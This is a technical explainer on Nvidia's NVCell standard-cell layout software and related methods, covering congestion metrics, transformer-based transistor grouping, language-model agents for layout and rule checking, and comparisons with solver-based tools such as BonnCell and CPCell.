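After 2021, Nvidia's researchers improved NVCell mostly by changing how it places transistors. They made it better at predicting crowded spots and later trained it to keep related transistors together. By March 2024, it could produce a clean layout for every single-row cell in a library of more than 1,000 cells.

### Why some cells had no room for wires

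Ho and colleagues published NVCell 2 in March 2023. To develop it, they collected 94 cells that were difficult for the original program. The cells have between 14 and 114 transistors, and 57 of them are flip-flops. A slide from their conference talk labels the set "tsmc5", which presumably means TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

Cells in such processes have fewer than five horizontal tracks for their internal wiring, and every net that passes over a column uses one track in that column. A transistor terminal that needs a wire also needs a contact, a small vertical connection up to M0, the lowest metal layer. The metal on top of the contact takes up part of a track, and the design rules require a gap between the end of that metal and the next piece. Where many contacts are close together, there may be no track left for a passing wire, even if the rest of the cell has plenty of room. Minimising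 the cell's width makes this worse because it packs the terminals closer together.

The original NVCell connected all the wires in only 14 of the 94 cells, and all 14 layouts broke design rules. Ho and colleagues chose these cells because they had wiring problems, so this is not a fair test of the original, but it gives a baseline for measuring what each of their three additions achieved.

### Counting contacts as well as wires

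The original program estimated crowding by counting the nets that passed over each position. NVCell 2 adds the pin density aware (PDA) congestion metric, which also counts contacts. It examines the cell through narrow windows and gives each window a score:

PDA congestion = contacts needed in the window + nets that cross the window without connecting to anything in it

Power and ground terminals need no contact, and neither does silicon that two neighbouring transistors share if nothing else connects to it, such as the internal point in the NAND gate's lower band.

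Ho and colleagues illustrate the metric with a 26-transistor cell. In one window, six nets need contacts. Two of them, S0 and NET035, also continue into other parts of the cell, but they already have contacts in the window and don't count again, so the score is 6 + 0 = 6. Another window also needs six contacts, but S0 and NET035 have no terminals there and must pass through, so its score is 6 + 2 = 8.

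The score for the whole cell can be the highest window score, the average, or the average of the worst few. Engineers set the width of the window from the process's rules for contacts and wire ends, so they can adapt the metric to a new process without training anything.

Ho and colleagues tested the metric by routing 2,240 placements and found a correlation of 0.95 with the average congestion in the finished wiring. When they added the metric to the placer's objective function, the router connected all the wires in 50 of the 94 hard cells, and 26 layouts were clean.

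### Predicting trouble column by column

A window score captures little of how one crowded area affects another, so NVCell 2 also has a neural network that examines the whole cell and predicts where wiring will fail. Ho and colleagues call it the lattice graph routability model because its input is a grid, or lattice, of the transistors' terminals. Additional nodes represent the nets, and each is linked to the terminals it must join and the grid points it may have to cross.

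To make training examples, Ho and colleagues ran the router on placements and recorded the columns where it left something unconnected. A failure counts most in its own column and less in columns further away. The training value for column k is

P(k) = r(k) × Σ e^(−(k − u)² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the failed columns u, r(k) is the share of column k's horizontal tracks in use, and σ sets how far the effect of a failure spreads. Suppose that one column fails, σ is one column, and the next column uses three of its four tracks. The value for that next column is 0.75 × 0.61, or about 0.46. A final smoothing step evens out the values.

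The network predicts this value and the congestion for every column. NVCell 2 multiplies the two to estimate how hard a column is to cross. It also multiplies the predicted value by the density of terminals, to estimate how hard they are to reach. It averages each product over the worst columns only, since one bad spot can make a cell impossible to wire, and adds the two averages. The placer then minimises

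cost = a × width + b × estimated wire length + c × PDA score + d × predicted trouble

With the model, the router completed 87 of the hard cells, and 60 were clean. The gain is surprisingly large, because the model's score correlated with wiring failures only slightly better than the PDA metric did on the 2,240 test placements (0.85 versus 0.84).

One prediction takes about half a second, over 1,000 times faster than running the router. But the placer needs a new prediction after every change it tries, so placement takes 4.33 times as long on average.

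### Letting the router choose the pins

The original placer fixed the position of each pin before routing began. The router then had to bring a wire to that exact spot, even if a spot one column away was much easier to reach. In NVCell 2, the router chooses each pin's position.

For every net that needs a pin, the program adds an imaginary point to the routing grid and links all the permitted pin positions to it. The maze router keeps the same search method and treats this point as one more terminal to reach. It can reach the point only through a permitted position, and the metal it draws at that position becomes the pin.

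Allowing pins to move made only six more cells routable, but 22 more cells had no design-rule violations. Moving pins therefore seems to help mainly with meeting the design rules.

| Version | Hard cells with all wires connected | Hard cells with clean layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Original NVCell | 14 | 0 |
| With the PDA metric | 50 | 26 (27.7%) |
| With the lattice graph model as well | 87 | 60 (63.8%) |
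| With pins chosen during routing as well | 93 | 82 (87.2%) |

Of the library's more than 1,000 single-row cells, 98.9% had clean layouts. The 12 hard cells that still failed are just over 1% of a library that size, so they account for essentially all the remaining failures.

Of the 82 newly wired cells with clean layouts, 26 were wider than the hand-drawn versions, 35 were the same width and 21 were narrower. In the full library, 4.3% of cells were wider and 13.9% were narrower.

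These figures include gains from an automatic search for good cost weights. The search runs placement, routing and repair with one set of weights, then uses the results to choose the next set. On the hard cells, it cut the number of wider layouts by 54% and raised the number of narrower ones by 18%. In the best example from the conference talk, a flip-flop shrank from a baseline of 42 gate strips to 33.

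### Grouping transistors with a transformer

NVCell 2 could wire more cells, but it was slow on large ones and made some of them too wide. *Novel Transformer Model Based Clustering Method for Standard Cell Design Automation* (Ho, Chandna and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems by dividing each cell's transistors into groups before placement. The placer can then search mainly among arrangements that keep each group together.

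A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, proposes the groups. A smaller network first turns each transistor into a list of 128 numbers. The transformer then revises each list by comparing that transistor with every other one in the cell. Each comparison accounts for how many steps apart the two are in the circuit and whether they could share silicon or a gate strip.

The researchers trained it on 250 clean layouts, with the aim of giving similar lists to transistors that sit next to each other. For each transistor v, training minimises

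−Σ log s(y_v · y_u) − Σ log s(−y_v · y_k)

In the formula, y is a transistor's list, u runs over its neighbours in the layout, and k runs over transistors chosen at random. The function s turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first sum keeps the lists of neighbours similar, and the second keeps the lists of random pairs different. The model never receives the design rules, so it can learn them only from layouts that obey them.

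A variant of PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, then turns the lists into groups. It follows an imaginary walk that starts at one transistor. At each step, the walk either follows a connection in the circuit or jumps to a transistor that the model rates as a good partner for the starting transistor. On average, the two options had nearly equal weight. The transistors the walk visits most often are the starting transistor's best partners, and a standard clustering program groups transistors whose walks have similar patterns.

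During placement, NVCell draws a box around each group of transistors and counts the transistors from other groups inside it. In one example, the first group's box contains three of these, which adds a penalty of 3. The placer can still split a group if that saves enough width or wire.

Counting outsiders is much quicker than running a neural network after every change. On hard cells with more than 80 transistors, the new version was 12.7 times as fast as NVCell 2. All 94 hard cells came out clean, and their average width fell from 34.97 gate strips to 33.60, compared with 33.90 for the hand-drawn versions.

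In the paper on the transformer, Ho and colleagues also compare all three versions on the full library:

| Version | Clean layouts | Narrower than hand-drawn | Same width | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NVCell | 91.2% | 11.8% | 77.6% | 1.8% |
| NVCell 2 | 98.8% | 13.7% | 80.1% | 4.3% |
| With transformer grouping | 100% | 14.5% | 83.3% | 2.2% |

The figures for NVCell 2 differ slightly from those in the 2023 paper. The abstract is more confusing, because Ho and colleagues write of "14.5% smaller cell width" when 14.5% is the share of cells that became narrower. The average saving must be far smaller, since most cells kept the same width.

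The test on the hard cells was also easier than it looks, because the model had trained on 59 of the 94, although the other 35 came out clean too.

The researchers compared the electrical behaviour of generated and hand-drawn layouts for eight flip-flops. The generated layouts improved performance by up to 7%, power by up to 8% and area by up to 4%. This gives some support to Dally's claim about power and delay, but these are the best results from a small selection of cells, and Ho and colleagues give no averages.

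### Proposing groups with a language model

The transformer needs clean layouts to learn from, but few exist when work on a new process begins. Clean layouts of difficult cells also tend to be wide, while more compact examples can teach the model to produce groups that are hard to wire.

Ho and Ren (2024), in *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which needed no training on layouts. They gave it the circuit, an existing layout, the current groups and advice from experienced designers. The model worked as an agent for up to 15 rounds. In each round it wrote out its reasoning, called a tool and received the result. The tools fetched the transistors connected to a given net, saved a set of groups with its score, or returned the best set so far.

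In one example, the agent began with the transistors on a net called NET027. The net had many connections and lay next to a gap in the silicon, so grouping its transistors better might close the gap and make the cell narrower.

A full layout took too long to produce in every round, so the agent relied on a quick score for each group:

score = (possible shared pieces of silicon + possible shared gate strips) / number of transistors

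The four transistors of a NAND gate, treated as one group, have three pairs of matching silicon terminals and two possible shared gate strips, for a score of (3 + 2) / 4 = 1.25. This slightly overstates how much they can share, because the two PMOS transistors touch at only one place and so can share either the power side or the output side, but not both.

Ho and Ren tested the agent on 17 flip-flops and similar storage cells in a 2-nanometre process. They compared it with two versions of the transformer, one trained on 124 layouts from the 2-nanometre process and the other on 512 from a 5-nanometre process. They also used simulated annealing to search for groups with a high quick score, starting from each transformer's results.

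| Method | Clean layouts out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained on 2 nm layouts | 13 |
| Transformer trained on 5 nm layouts | 16 |
| Annealing, starting from the 2 nm model's results | 10 |
| Annealing, starting from the 5 nm model's results | 13 |
| Language model agent, from either starting point | 17 |

Fewer cells were clean after annealing than before, which Ho and Ren attribute to the roughness of the score. The agent used the same score but could also consider the layout and the designers' advice. The transformer trained on the older process produced more clean layouts than the one trained on the new process, so some of what it learned seems to carry over from one process to the next.

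The paper's headline result is a cell area up to 19.4% smaller. The agent achieved this by narrowing one cell from 31 gate strips to 25, starting from the 5-nanometre model's layout, but the 2-nanometre model had already produced a 26-strip layout of the same cell. The average savings were 4.48% over the 2-nanometre model and 4.82% over the 5-nanometre one. Compared with the better of the two models' layouts for each cell, the agent made seven of 16 cells narrower and left nine unchanged, for an average saving of about 2.4%. One further cell had no clean layout until the agent fixed it. Ho and Ren don't compare any of these cells with hand-drawn versions.

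### Writing the rule checker for a new process

NVCell also needs its own simplified design rule checker for each process, because commercial checkers are too slow to run repeatedly during layout. On a cell with 22 transistors, NVCell's checker takes 0.05 seconds and a commercial one takes 215 seconds. *DRC-Coder* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2024) reports that writing such a checker usually takes experienced engineers several weeks.

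Chang and colleagues gave the job to two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a process below 3 nanometres. One agent interprets the manufacturer's text and diagrams for a rule, and the other writes the check in Python. A program runs the code on 207 cell layouts and compares the results with those of a commercial checker, and the agents revise the code until the results match. NVCell made the layouts with its rule repair switched off so that they would contain many violations.

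The comparison is necessary because the written rules can be incomplete. One rule's description covered only the gap between pieces of M0 metal, but the commercial checker also flagged metal too close to the edge of the cell. The agents had to infer the edge requirement from the marked violations.

The final code matched the commercial checker exactly for all seven rules tested, after an average of three and a half minutes per rule. A single request to the same model, without feedback, scored an average of 0.63 out of a perfect 1. The match may not hold for other layouts, because Chang and colleagues measured it on the same 207 layouts that the agents had used to correct their code.

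The following year, *Marco* (Ho, Gong and colleagues, 2025) described a common framework for chip design agents that covers both DRC-Coder and the layout agent. It repeated the earlier results and added no new ones for cell layout.

### Rearranging the circuit itself

All the methods so far treat the netlist as fixed, but some cells are easier to wire with their transistors connected in a different order. In the NAND gate, for example, swapping the two NMOS transistors between the output and ground leaves the logic unchanged but gives each a different neighbour.

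*TOPCELL* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to suggest such swaps. The model outputs the net where a swap might help, and an ordinary program makes the swap without changing the cell's function. Most of the team is at the University of Maryland, and two members list Nvidia as their affiliation.

For training and testing, the team generated 7,918 netlists covering every three-input logic function except the two constant ones. NVCell 2 could not wire 2,039 of them, just over a quarter, in a 2-nanometre process, though a real library would not include many of these circuits. The trained model's swaps let NVCell 2 wire 77.3% of the test netlists it had failed on, compared with 53.0% for the same model before training and 56.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Much of the benefit may therefore come from trying almost any different order, but Song and colleagues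 don't report results for random swaps.

### Is there an NVCell 3?

Nvidia does not appear to have published a paper on an NVCell 3. As of August 2026, *Circuits and VLSI Design*, a list of Nvidia's research papers, included NVCell 2 and the later work on grouping, but no NVCell 3. *TOPCELL*, published in April 2026, still refers to the program as NVCell 2. When Dally spoke of "NVCell 2 or 3", he may have meant NVCell 2 with the later additions, or a version Nvidia has not made public.

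Dally called NVCell "a program based on reinforcement learning" (RL), but none of the additions that made it possible to wire the 94 hard cells uses RL. In 2023, Ho and colleagues listed greater use of RL as future work.

He also said the job runs on one GPU, but the papers on the original NVCell, NVCell 2 and the transformer all describe a server with Intel CPUs. Nvidia may have rewritten parts of the software for GPUs since then.

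The published results for complete libraries also leave out cells two or more rows tall. Ho and colleagues planned to extend NVCell 2 to taller cells, but none of the later papers on grouping reports results for them.

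## What does the overnight figure cover?

The overnight figure most likely covers cell layout, since that is what Nvidia's NVCell papers describe. A finished library also needs other work, such as choosing the cells' height and measuring how fast they switch. Dally didn't say whether the overnight run includes any of this, or whether the old ten months did.

### From a couple of days to one night

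Nvidia has made the claim publicly at least three times:

| Date | By hand | With NVCell | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 10 people, "months" | A couple of days | "A few challenging cells" |
| 2022 | About 10 people, "the better part of a year" | A couple of GPUs for a few days | 8% of cells |
| March 2026 | 8 people, about 10 months | One GPU overnight | Not mentioned |

The first version comes from NVIDIA's *Silicon Express Lanes*, a blog post about Dally's keynote at the conference where Ren and colleagues presented NVCell. The second comes from a talk at GTC the following year, which PC Gamer quoted at length.

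The figures for manual work are fairly consistent. Ten people working for most of a year is between 60 and 120 person-months, which includes the 2026 figure of 80. The computing time has dropped a lot. If the 2022 figure meant two GPUs for three days, a 12-hour night on one GPU is a twelfth of that. Faster GPUs and better software could plausibly explain the difference, since grouping the transistors alone made NVCell 12.7 times as fast on the largest cells. But the jobs may have differed in size, since Dally spoke of "many thousands" of cells in 2022 and of 2,500 to 3,000 in 2026.

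In 2022, Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying the tool had completed 92% of the library "with no design rule or electrical rule errors". This standard for finished work does not cover speed or power use. In 2026 he also made claims about quality, but did not say what share of the library the program completes without help.

It is also unclear when Nvidia began to rely on the program. In 2021 Dally said the company had used "some of these techniques" for its existing GPUs, but his keynote covered several techniques besides NVCell. A slide from Ho and colleagues' talk in March 2023 still described cell layout as "mostly by hand today", with a turnaround of a few months per library. The slide may describe the industry in general. If it describes Nvidia, the earlier statements were about what NVCell could do rather than how Nvidia usually worked at the time.

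### Hours per cell, then seconds

At 168 working hours a month, Dally's figure of 80 person-months comes to 13,440 hours, or about 4.5 to 5.4 hours per cell. If the overnight run lasts 12 hours, the program would take 14 to 17 seconds per cell, about 1/1,100 of the time people spent.

In 2021 NVCell took between a few seconds and a few minutes on most cells, and a couple of hours on the largest. At an average of one minute per cell, running them one after another would take 42 to 50 hours. That is close to the times Dally gave in 2021 and 2022, so his figures fit the speed of the original program reasonably well.

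NVCell would have to work on about four cells at once to finish overnight at that speed. This is easy to arrange because each cell is a separate job. The slowest cells matter more. If 1% of the library took two hours per cell, those 25 to 30 cells alone would take 50 to 60 hours to run one at a time. An overnight run therefore needs faster software for large cells, many jobs in parallel, or both.

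The time needed also depends on how many times each cell is laid out. NVCell 2 lays out each cell repeatedly to find good cost weights. With ten tries per cell, a 12-hour night would leave less than two seconds for each complete layout if they ran one at a time. Ho and Ren ran their language model agent ten times on each difficult cell, and their method lets designers repeat the whole process until the cell is good enough. Dally did not say whether the overnight run includes searches like these. Without them, NVCell might still produce a clean library in a night, but some of its cells would probably be wider.

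Engineers also need time to lay out the cells that the program can't finish. If each cell took the average time by hand, the 8% left over in 2022 would take 6.4 person-months, or more than three weeks for a team of eight. The 1.1% that NVCell 2 could not finish would take about 0.9 person-months. Both estimates are probably too low, because the leftover cells are likely to be harder than average. If they took three times as long, the totals would be about 19 and 2.6 person-months.

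So in 2022 the program would have finished its share of the library in "a few days", but people would have needed several more weeks or even months to complete the rest. Raising that share from 92% to 100% may have shortened the whole job more than any increase in the program's speed.

### What else does a library need?

NVCell turns a netlist and a description of the cell architecture into a finished layout. Much of the remaining work on a library comes before or after this step:

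| Task | Nvidia's published work |
|---|---|
| Encoding the new design rules | Language model agents wrote checks for seven rules |
| Choosing the cell architecture | People supply it to NVCell |
| Choosing transistor sizes | People supply them to NVCell |
| Laying out single-row cells | Automatic, with clean layouts for one complete library |
| Laying out taller cells | No results |
| Measuring timing and power | Results for eight flip-flops |
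| Checking cells on silicon | No results |

Chang and colleagues' agents helped to write the checker, but to encode the rules, engineers also have to update the maze router and Sticks, and perhaps retrain the neural networks. Dally's "overnight" could cover only the run that follows this preparation.

The cell architecture is the set of decisions that all the cells share, such as their height, the number of tracks, the position of the power rails and the layer that holds the pins. A poor choice affects every cell, and NVCell can't correct it.

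A new process may also require different transistor sizes. In Cornell's three-input NAND cell, the PMOS transistors are about 1.5 times as wide as the NMOS ones because they carry less current for their width, and another process may need a different ratio. NVCell receives the sizes with the netlist and does not choose them, so someone has to decide whether the old ones still work.

Characterisation follows layout and measures each cell's timing and power in simulation. Software first calculates the unwanted resistance and capacitance of the wires and transistors from the finished layout. For the Cornell NAND cell, which has only six transistors, the resulting description is a couple of hundred lines long. Other software then simulates the cell under many conditions and stores the results in tables.

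One such table has 49 values, giving the delay from a single input to the output for seven input speeds and seven loads. The cell has three inputs and needs separate tables for a rising and a falling output, so it has 6 × 49 = 294 delay values. The Cornell library comes in typical, best-case and worst-case versions, which brings the total to 882. At 882 values per cell, a library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells would need 2.2 to 2.6 million delay values, not counting power figures. Each value comes from at least one circuit simulation, though one simulation can supply more than one value.

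Characterisation takes mostly computer time, because commercial software can run the simulations with little human help. For example, *Orthrus* (2025) describes a system for designing circuits and cells together, which generates layouts with its own program and then uses Cadence's Liberate software for delay and power. If Dally's comparison of power and delay applies to the whole library, Nvidia must have characterised a fair number of cells, but it could have done so in the days after the overnight run.

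Software can use the finished cell to produce most of the other simplified descriptions that the design tools need. But if the cell changes later, its files have to change too.

The last step is to test the cells on silicon. Simulations rely on the manufacturer's models of its transistors, which may be inaccurate for a new process, so library developers often put sample cells on a test chip and measure them. Manufacturing that chip takes months, even if the layouts were generated quickly. Nvidia's papers on NVCell report no test-chip measurements.

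The comparison between 80 person-months and one night is therefore hard to interpret. If the old figure included characterisation and testing but the new one covers only layout, the comparison exaggerates the saving. The 2021 blog post suggests the comparison is fairer than that, because NVIDIA described the ten-person job as laying out cells. But in 2026 Dally used the broader word "port" without defining it.

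### The cost of building the tool

The overnight figure also excludes the work of developing NVCell, which took more than three years. Ren and colleagues described a working program in 2020, and Nvidia reported clean layouts for every single-row cell in March 2024. The 2021 paper has three authors, the 2023 paper eight and the 2024 paper seven, though they presumably had other work.

If the equivalent of five people worked on NVCell full time for four years, that would be 240 person-months, as much as three manual ports by Dally's figure. Nvidia's main line of GPUs moved to a new process at most four times in 12 years, so NVCell would take a long time to save as much layout labour as went into developing it. It would do so sooner if Nvidia keeps several libraries or ports them to both TSMC's and Samsung's processes. Getting a library sooner may justify the investment in any case.

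### Trying out cells before the process is final

A fast port also lets engineers compare libraries they wouldn't have time to draw by hand. At 80 person-months per library, drawing libraries for four cell architectures would take 320 person-months. With an overnight program, the layouts would take four nights, plus the time to set up and characterise each version.

The best architecture is hard to choose without finished layouts. In imec's figures for the 2-nanometre class, a cell has six tracks and is 132 nanometres tall. Removing a track would cut the height to 110 nanometres if the spacing stayed the same, but the cell might need to be wider to fit its wires into the remaining tracks. A cell 20 gate strips wide would save no area if it grew to 24 strips, since 20 × 132 and 24 × 110 both equal 2,640. An inverter might not grow, while a crowded flip-flop might grow by more than that. The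 result for a chip depends on which cells it uses most, so engineers need to lay out the library and build test circuits with it.

Design-technology co-optimisation means adjusting a manufacturing process and its circuits together. The manufacturer might relax a design rule that makes many cells wider, or keep a difficult rule that adds little area. These decisions are most useful while the process is still under development, but the rules also tend to change then, so a team may have to redraw finished cells. Ho and colleagues list co-optimisation as a benefit of automatic layout, along with faster turnaround and more custom cells.

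One choice is the ratio between the spacing of the gate strips and that of the metal wires above them, which engineers call the gear ratio. If the strips are 48 nanometres apart and the wires 32, for example, there are three wires for every two strips. More wires can make a cell easier to connect, but they no longer line up with every strip. *An Extended Study of Gear-Ratio-Aware Standard Cell Layout Generation for DTCO Exploration* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called CPCell that can lay out cells for any gear ratio and for different offsets between the wires and the strips, so an engineer can change the ratio and generate new cells to see the effect.

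The search itself can also be automated. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026), from Fudan University and the Shanghai company PFTN Semiconductors, describes a system that varies the design rules and the manufacturing steps together. For each combination, it simulates the process and estimates the yield (the share of working chips) and the manufacturing cost. It also characterises cells and uses them in test circuits to estimate speed, power and area. A statistical method then selects the next combination to try, using a mix of quick, rough evaluations and slower, more accurate ones.

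The researchers compared the system's choices with two standard versions of the technology under 1,001 weightings of the goals. The system's choices beat both standard versions in 73.9% of cases. For a similar amount of computing, the system also scored 94.3% higher than random search on a measure of how good and varied the resulting trade-offs were. It scored 103.4% higher than the same kind of search without the low-compute evaluations, so this simpler search did slightly worse than random search. Testing many options with little computing seems to have mattered more than choosing them cleverly, which is a good argument for fast cell layout.

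Automatic layout also makes it practical to design cells for a particular chip. If a circuit uses the same small group of gates thousands of times, an engineer can combine them into one cell and keep some of the wiring inside it. *Orthrus* does this automatically, starting from a few basic cells and adding new ones made from parts of the circuit. It also considers several layouts for each cell, some with more rows than others. Three layouts for each of ten cells give 59,049 possible libraries, far too many to draw or test one by one.

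Nvidia has not published a study of this kind with NVCell. Nvidia depends on outside manufacturers, so it can choose its own cells but can only ask TSMC or Samsung to change a design rule. NVCell would still let Nvidia check quickly whether a change is worth asking for.

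## Do other methods lay out cells as well?

Cells can be laid out automatically without reinforcement learning. Researchers at the University of Bonn and IBM have laid out a complete library for a 2-nanometre production processor with a program called BonnCell. BonnCell and several academic programs rely on exact solvers. These search for a layout that satisfies every design rule in a mathematical model, and they can often prove that no better layout exists.

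### BonnCell

BonnCell is older than NVCell. *BonnCell* (Hougardy, Nieberg and Schneider, 2013) presented an early version of the program for the small cells in densely packed arrays such as on-chip memory. Engineers had drawn these cells by hand until then. The researchers expected a first layout for one memory design to take at least three months, but it took about a month and a half. At that stage, they aimed for a layout with almost no rule violations. *Automatic Cell Layout in the 7nm Era* (Cremer, Hougardy and colleagues, 2017) reported that the program could produce clean 7-nanometre layouts with no manual work.

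Nvidia's researchers have acknowledged that methods other than RL can work well. In 2020 Ren and colleagues wrote that integer programming, one of the methods BonnCell uses, could route very complex 7-nanometre cells. Ho and Ren later named BonnCell alongside NVCell as a tool that produces high-quality layouts for advanced processes.

The best evidence comes from *Optimal Transistor-Level Layout of Single- and Multi-Row Cells for 2nm and Beyond*, in which Hougardy, Klotz and colleagues used the program BonnCell to lay out every cell in a library of several hundred, each with 2 to 160 transistors. BonnCell also handles cells two or more rows tall, which Nvidia's published results for complete libraries don't include.

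### How a design rule becomes a constraint

Suppose that two wires on the same track must have at least two empty grid points between them. Kahng, Kang and colleagues, in *Au-MEDAL*, use a rule like this to explain their routing program. Number the points on the track from left to right. Let R₃ be 1 if a wire has its right end at point 3, and 0 otherwise. Let L₄ and L₅ be 1 if a wire has its left end at point 4 or 5. The rule then becomes two inequalities:

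R₃ + L₄ ≤ 1

R₃ + L₅ ≤ 1

If a wire ends at point 3, R₃ is 1, so L₄ and L₅ must both be 0 and the next wire can't start before point 6. The program writes the same pair of inequalities for every point on every track.

Transistors need constraints too. In Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *SP&R*, each transistor has a position x and a width w. If transistor t stands to the right of transistor s, one of these must hold:

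x_t = x_s + w_s (they touch, which is allowed only if the facing terminals belong to the same net)

x_t ≥ x_s + w_s + d (they leave a gap of at least d)

The program treats each connection as a flow. One unit leaves the first terminal and arrives at the second, and at every other point the flow in equals the flow out. Only an unbroken path of metal can satisfy this. The terminals move with the transistors, so the solver chooses placement and wiring together, whereas NVCell places the transistors first.

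The solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. Each time it fixes one value, it works out what follows for the others, and when it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries something else. The programs differ mainly in the kind of solver:

- BonnCell uses integer programming, which works with whole numbers and linear inequalities, and a satisfiability solver, which works with true-or-false statements, for quick checks of whether the wires fit.
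- SP&R uses a satisfiability solver that can also handle whole numbers.
- CPCell, the program from Cheng and colleagues that can vary the gear ratio, uses constraint programming. Its solver, Google's CP-SAT, combines techniques from the other two.

Chia-Tung Ho, who worked on SP&R, was later the lead author of the NVCell 2 paper, so Nvidia's team knew the solver approach well.

### Proving that no better layout exists

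BonnCell chooses a cell width, then searches for a wirable placement of that width. It adds transistors one at a time. If the remaining transistors can't fit, or the wires clearly can't, it rules out every placement that begins the same way. If the search ends without a result, no layout of that width exists under the rules. BonnCell can also prove that a layout's wire length is optimal, which NVCell's simulated annealing can't do. For a two-row storage cell with 28 transistors, Hougardy and colleagues report that BonnCell found a layout and proved its wire length optimal in 60 seconds.

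CPCell minimises a weighted sum in which one gate strip of width counts 1,000 times as much as one unit of wire. As it runs, it tracks the lowest sum found so far and a lower bound that no layout can beat. When the two are equal, the best layout found is optimal. Proving this can take much longer than finding the layout. In one run on a 24-transistor flip-flop, CPCell found its best layout within 672 seconds, then spent 13,062 seconds, over three and a half hours, proving it optimal. Cheng and colleagues reduced the total time for this cell to 106 seconds by tightening the lower bound, adding secondary goals to guide the search and grouping related transistors.

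Large cells are still difficult. Six transistors can stand in a row in 720 different orders, and twelve can do so in 479 million. These are CPCell's best times on a desktop computer:

| Cell | Transistors | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 24 | 106 seconds |
| Flip-flop | 28 | 1.8 hours |
| Flip-flop | 32 | 17 minutes |
| Flip-flop | 34 | 19.5 hours |
| Two-bit flip-flop | 44 | 4.4 hours, with an early stop |
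| Buffer | 48 | 9 minutes, with an early stop |

Difficulty clearly depends on more than the number of transistors, since the buffer's five nets and many identical transistors make it much easier to lay out than its size suggests.

Because CPCell stopped early on the two-bit flip-flop, it proved that no narrower layout exists, but not that the wires are as short as possible. It stopped when the score it minimizes was within 1% of the lower bound. The cell is 25 gate strips wide and each strip adds 1,000 to the score, so a 1% gap is roughly 250, less than removing one strip would save. With a gap of 0.5%, the run took almost 41 hours and produced a layout of the same width with 16% less wire. Strictly, the proof also covers only layouts that keep CPCell's groups of transistors together. On the 28-transistor flip-flop, larger groups left no valid layout.

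BonnCell has a similar limit. For clock buffers with more than 200 transistors, Hougardy and colleagues no longer try to prove that the layout is optimal. They divide the circuit into blocks, arrange the blocks, and then lay out the cell piece by piece.

Most cells in a library are much smaller than this. SP&R laid out all 183 cells of an academic 7-nanometre library, and its layouts were on average 0.1 gate strips narrower than the existing ones. On one desktop, it averaged about 4 minutes on each of 142 logic gates and just under 16 minutes on each of 23 storage cells, or about 16 hours for all 165. At that rate, 2,500 cells would take about ten days on one desktop, or one night on 20. An industrial library would contain harder cells, but an overnight port doesn't seem to depend on RL either.

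### When the model leaves out a rule

A proof of optimality applies only to the rules in the model. Kahng and colleagues ran a commercial checker on 169 cells from Csyn-fp, an earlier academic program that also uses solvers, and found violations in 77 of them. They then rewired the cells without moving the transistors, using Au-MEDAL, whose model includes more of the rules, which removed all the violations. Au-MEDAL has an easier task because it does only the routing. It wired 93.7% of all the cells in the study in under five minutes.

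Solver-based layout also needs someone to write the constraints, which Ren and colleagues gave as one reason for using RL. Chen and colleagues call this step the method's main bottleneck. They write that by the time academic programs support a new process, the industry has already explored its design options by hand. The older programs recorded where each wire ended but had no variables for cut masks, so they couldn't express a rule about the distance between cuts.

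Chen and colleagues' AutoDRI system uses language model agents to write the constraints for CPCell. The agents turn each rule into a list of local patterns that must never occur. In the example above, one such pattern is a right end at point 3 together with a left end at point 4. The agents integrated the rules correctly in all 33 cases with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and in 32 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Layout took about as long with these constraints as with hand-written ones. If this also works on a manufacturer's full rule set, RL loses much of the advantage of not needing hand-written rules.

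### Language models as layout designers

Language models can also make a solver faster. Song and colleagues combined TOPCELL, their model for reordering a cell's connections, with SO3-Cell, an academic program that normally searches the possible orders itself and uses integer programming for the layout. In tests on ten 7-nanometre gates with up to 12 transistors, the combination matched the quality of SO3-Cell alone on nine and did worse on the tenth.

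The average speedup was 86 times, but most of that comes from one gate, whose time fell from almost ten hours to 63 seconds, a speedup of 562 times. The median, about 17 times, is a better guide to the speedup for a typical gate.

TOPCELL also provides some evidence for RL. Song and colleagues trained the model by rewarding it for swaps that a neural network rated as easy to wire. When they instead trained the same model to copy the best-rated swaps, the share of difficult cells that NVCell 2 could wire levelled off at 57%, compared with 77% for RL. Several swaps can work equally well for one cell, so training the model to treat only one as correct works poorly.

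A language model agent can also draw the whole layout. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 165 tasks from 13 process kits, ranging from 3 to 180 nanometres. Most of the circuits are not standard cells, and many are analog. The agent receives a netlist and ordinary design software, and has 1 to 12 hours per task. A separate program then repeats the DRC and LVS tests and simulates the layout. A layout that fails any required check scores zero. The others score up to 100 for electrical performance and area, and exceeding one target can't make up for missing another.

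Li and colleagues tested seven models on 40 of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average on the 21 public tasks, at 80.26, and GPT-6.1 Sol had the best on the 19 private ones, at 67.01. More reasoning didn't always help. Astra's public average fell to 77.23 at a higher setting. Given one hour to lay out a small amplifier, five of the seven models produced a valid layout at high effort, with scores from about 70 to 96.

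These results are impressive for general-purpose models, but a cell library needs every cell to be clean. Sol cost $7.19 per private task, not counting software licences. At that price, 2,500 cells would cost about $18,000, far less than the cost of 80 person-months of work. Reliability is a bigger obstacle than cost, and so is time, because NVCell needs only seconds or minutes for most cells.

### Comparing the results

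| Method | What it optimises | Largest cells | Process | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVCell and its successors | Width, wire length and routability | At least 114 transistors | Industrial, probably 5 nm | Seconds to a couple of hours per cell (2021 version) |
| BonnCell | Width, then wire length | 160 transistors in the library, over 200 in clock buffers | Industrial 2 nm | 60 seconds for 28 transistors (research kit) |
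| SP&R | Width, then use of the top metal layer, then wire length | 36 transistors | Academic 7 nm | 1.7 hours for the largest cell |
| CPCell | Mainly width, then wire length and secondary goals | 48 transistors | Academic kit | 106 seconds for 24 transistors, 4.4 hours for 44 |
| TOPCELL with SO3-Cell | Order of connections, then layout | 12 transistors | 7 nm | 2 seconds to 25 minutes |
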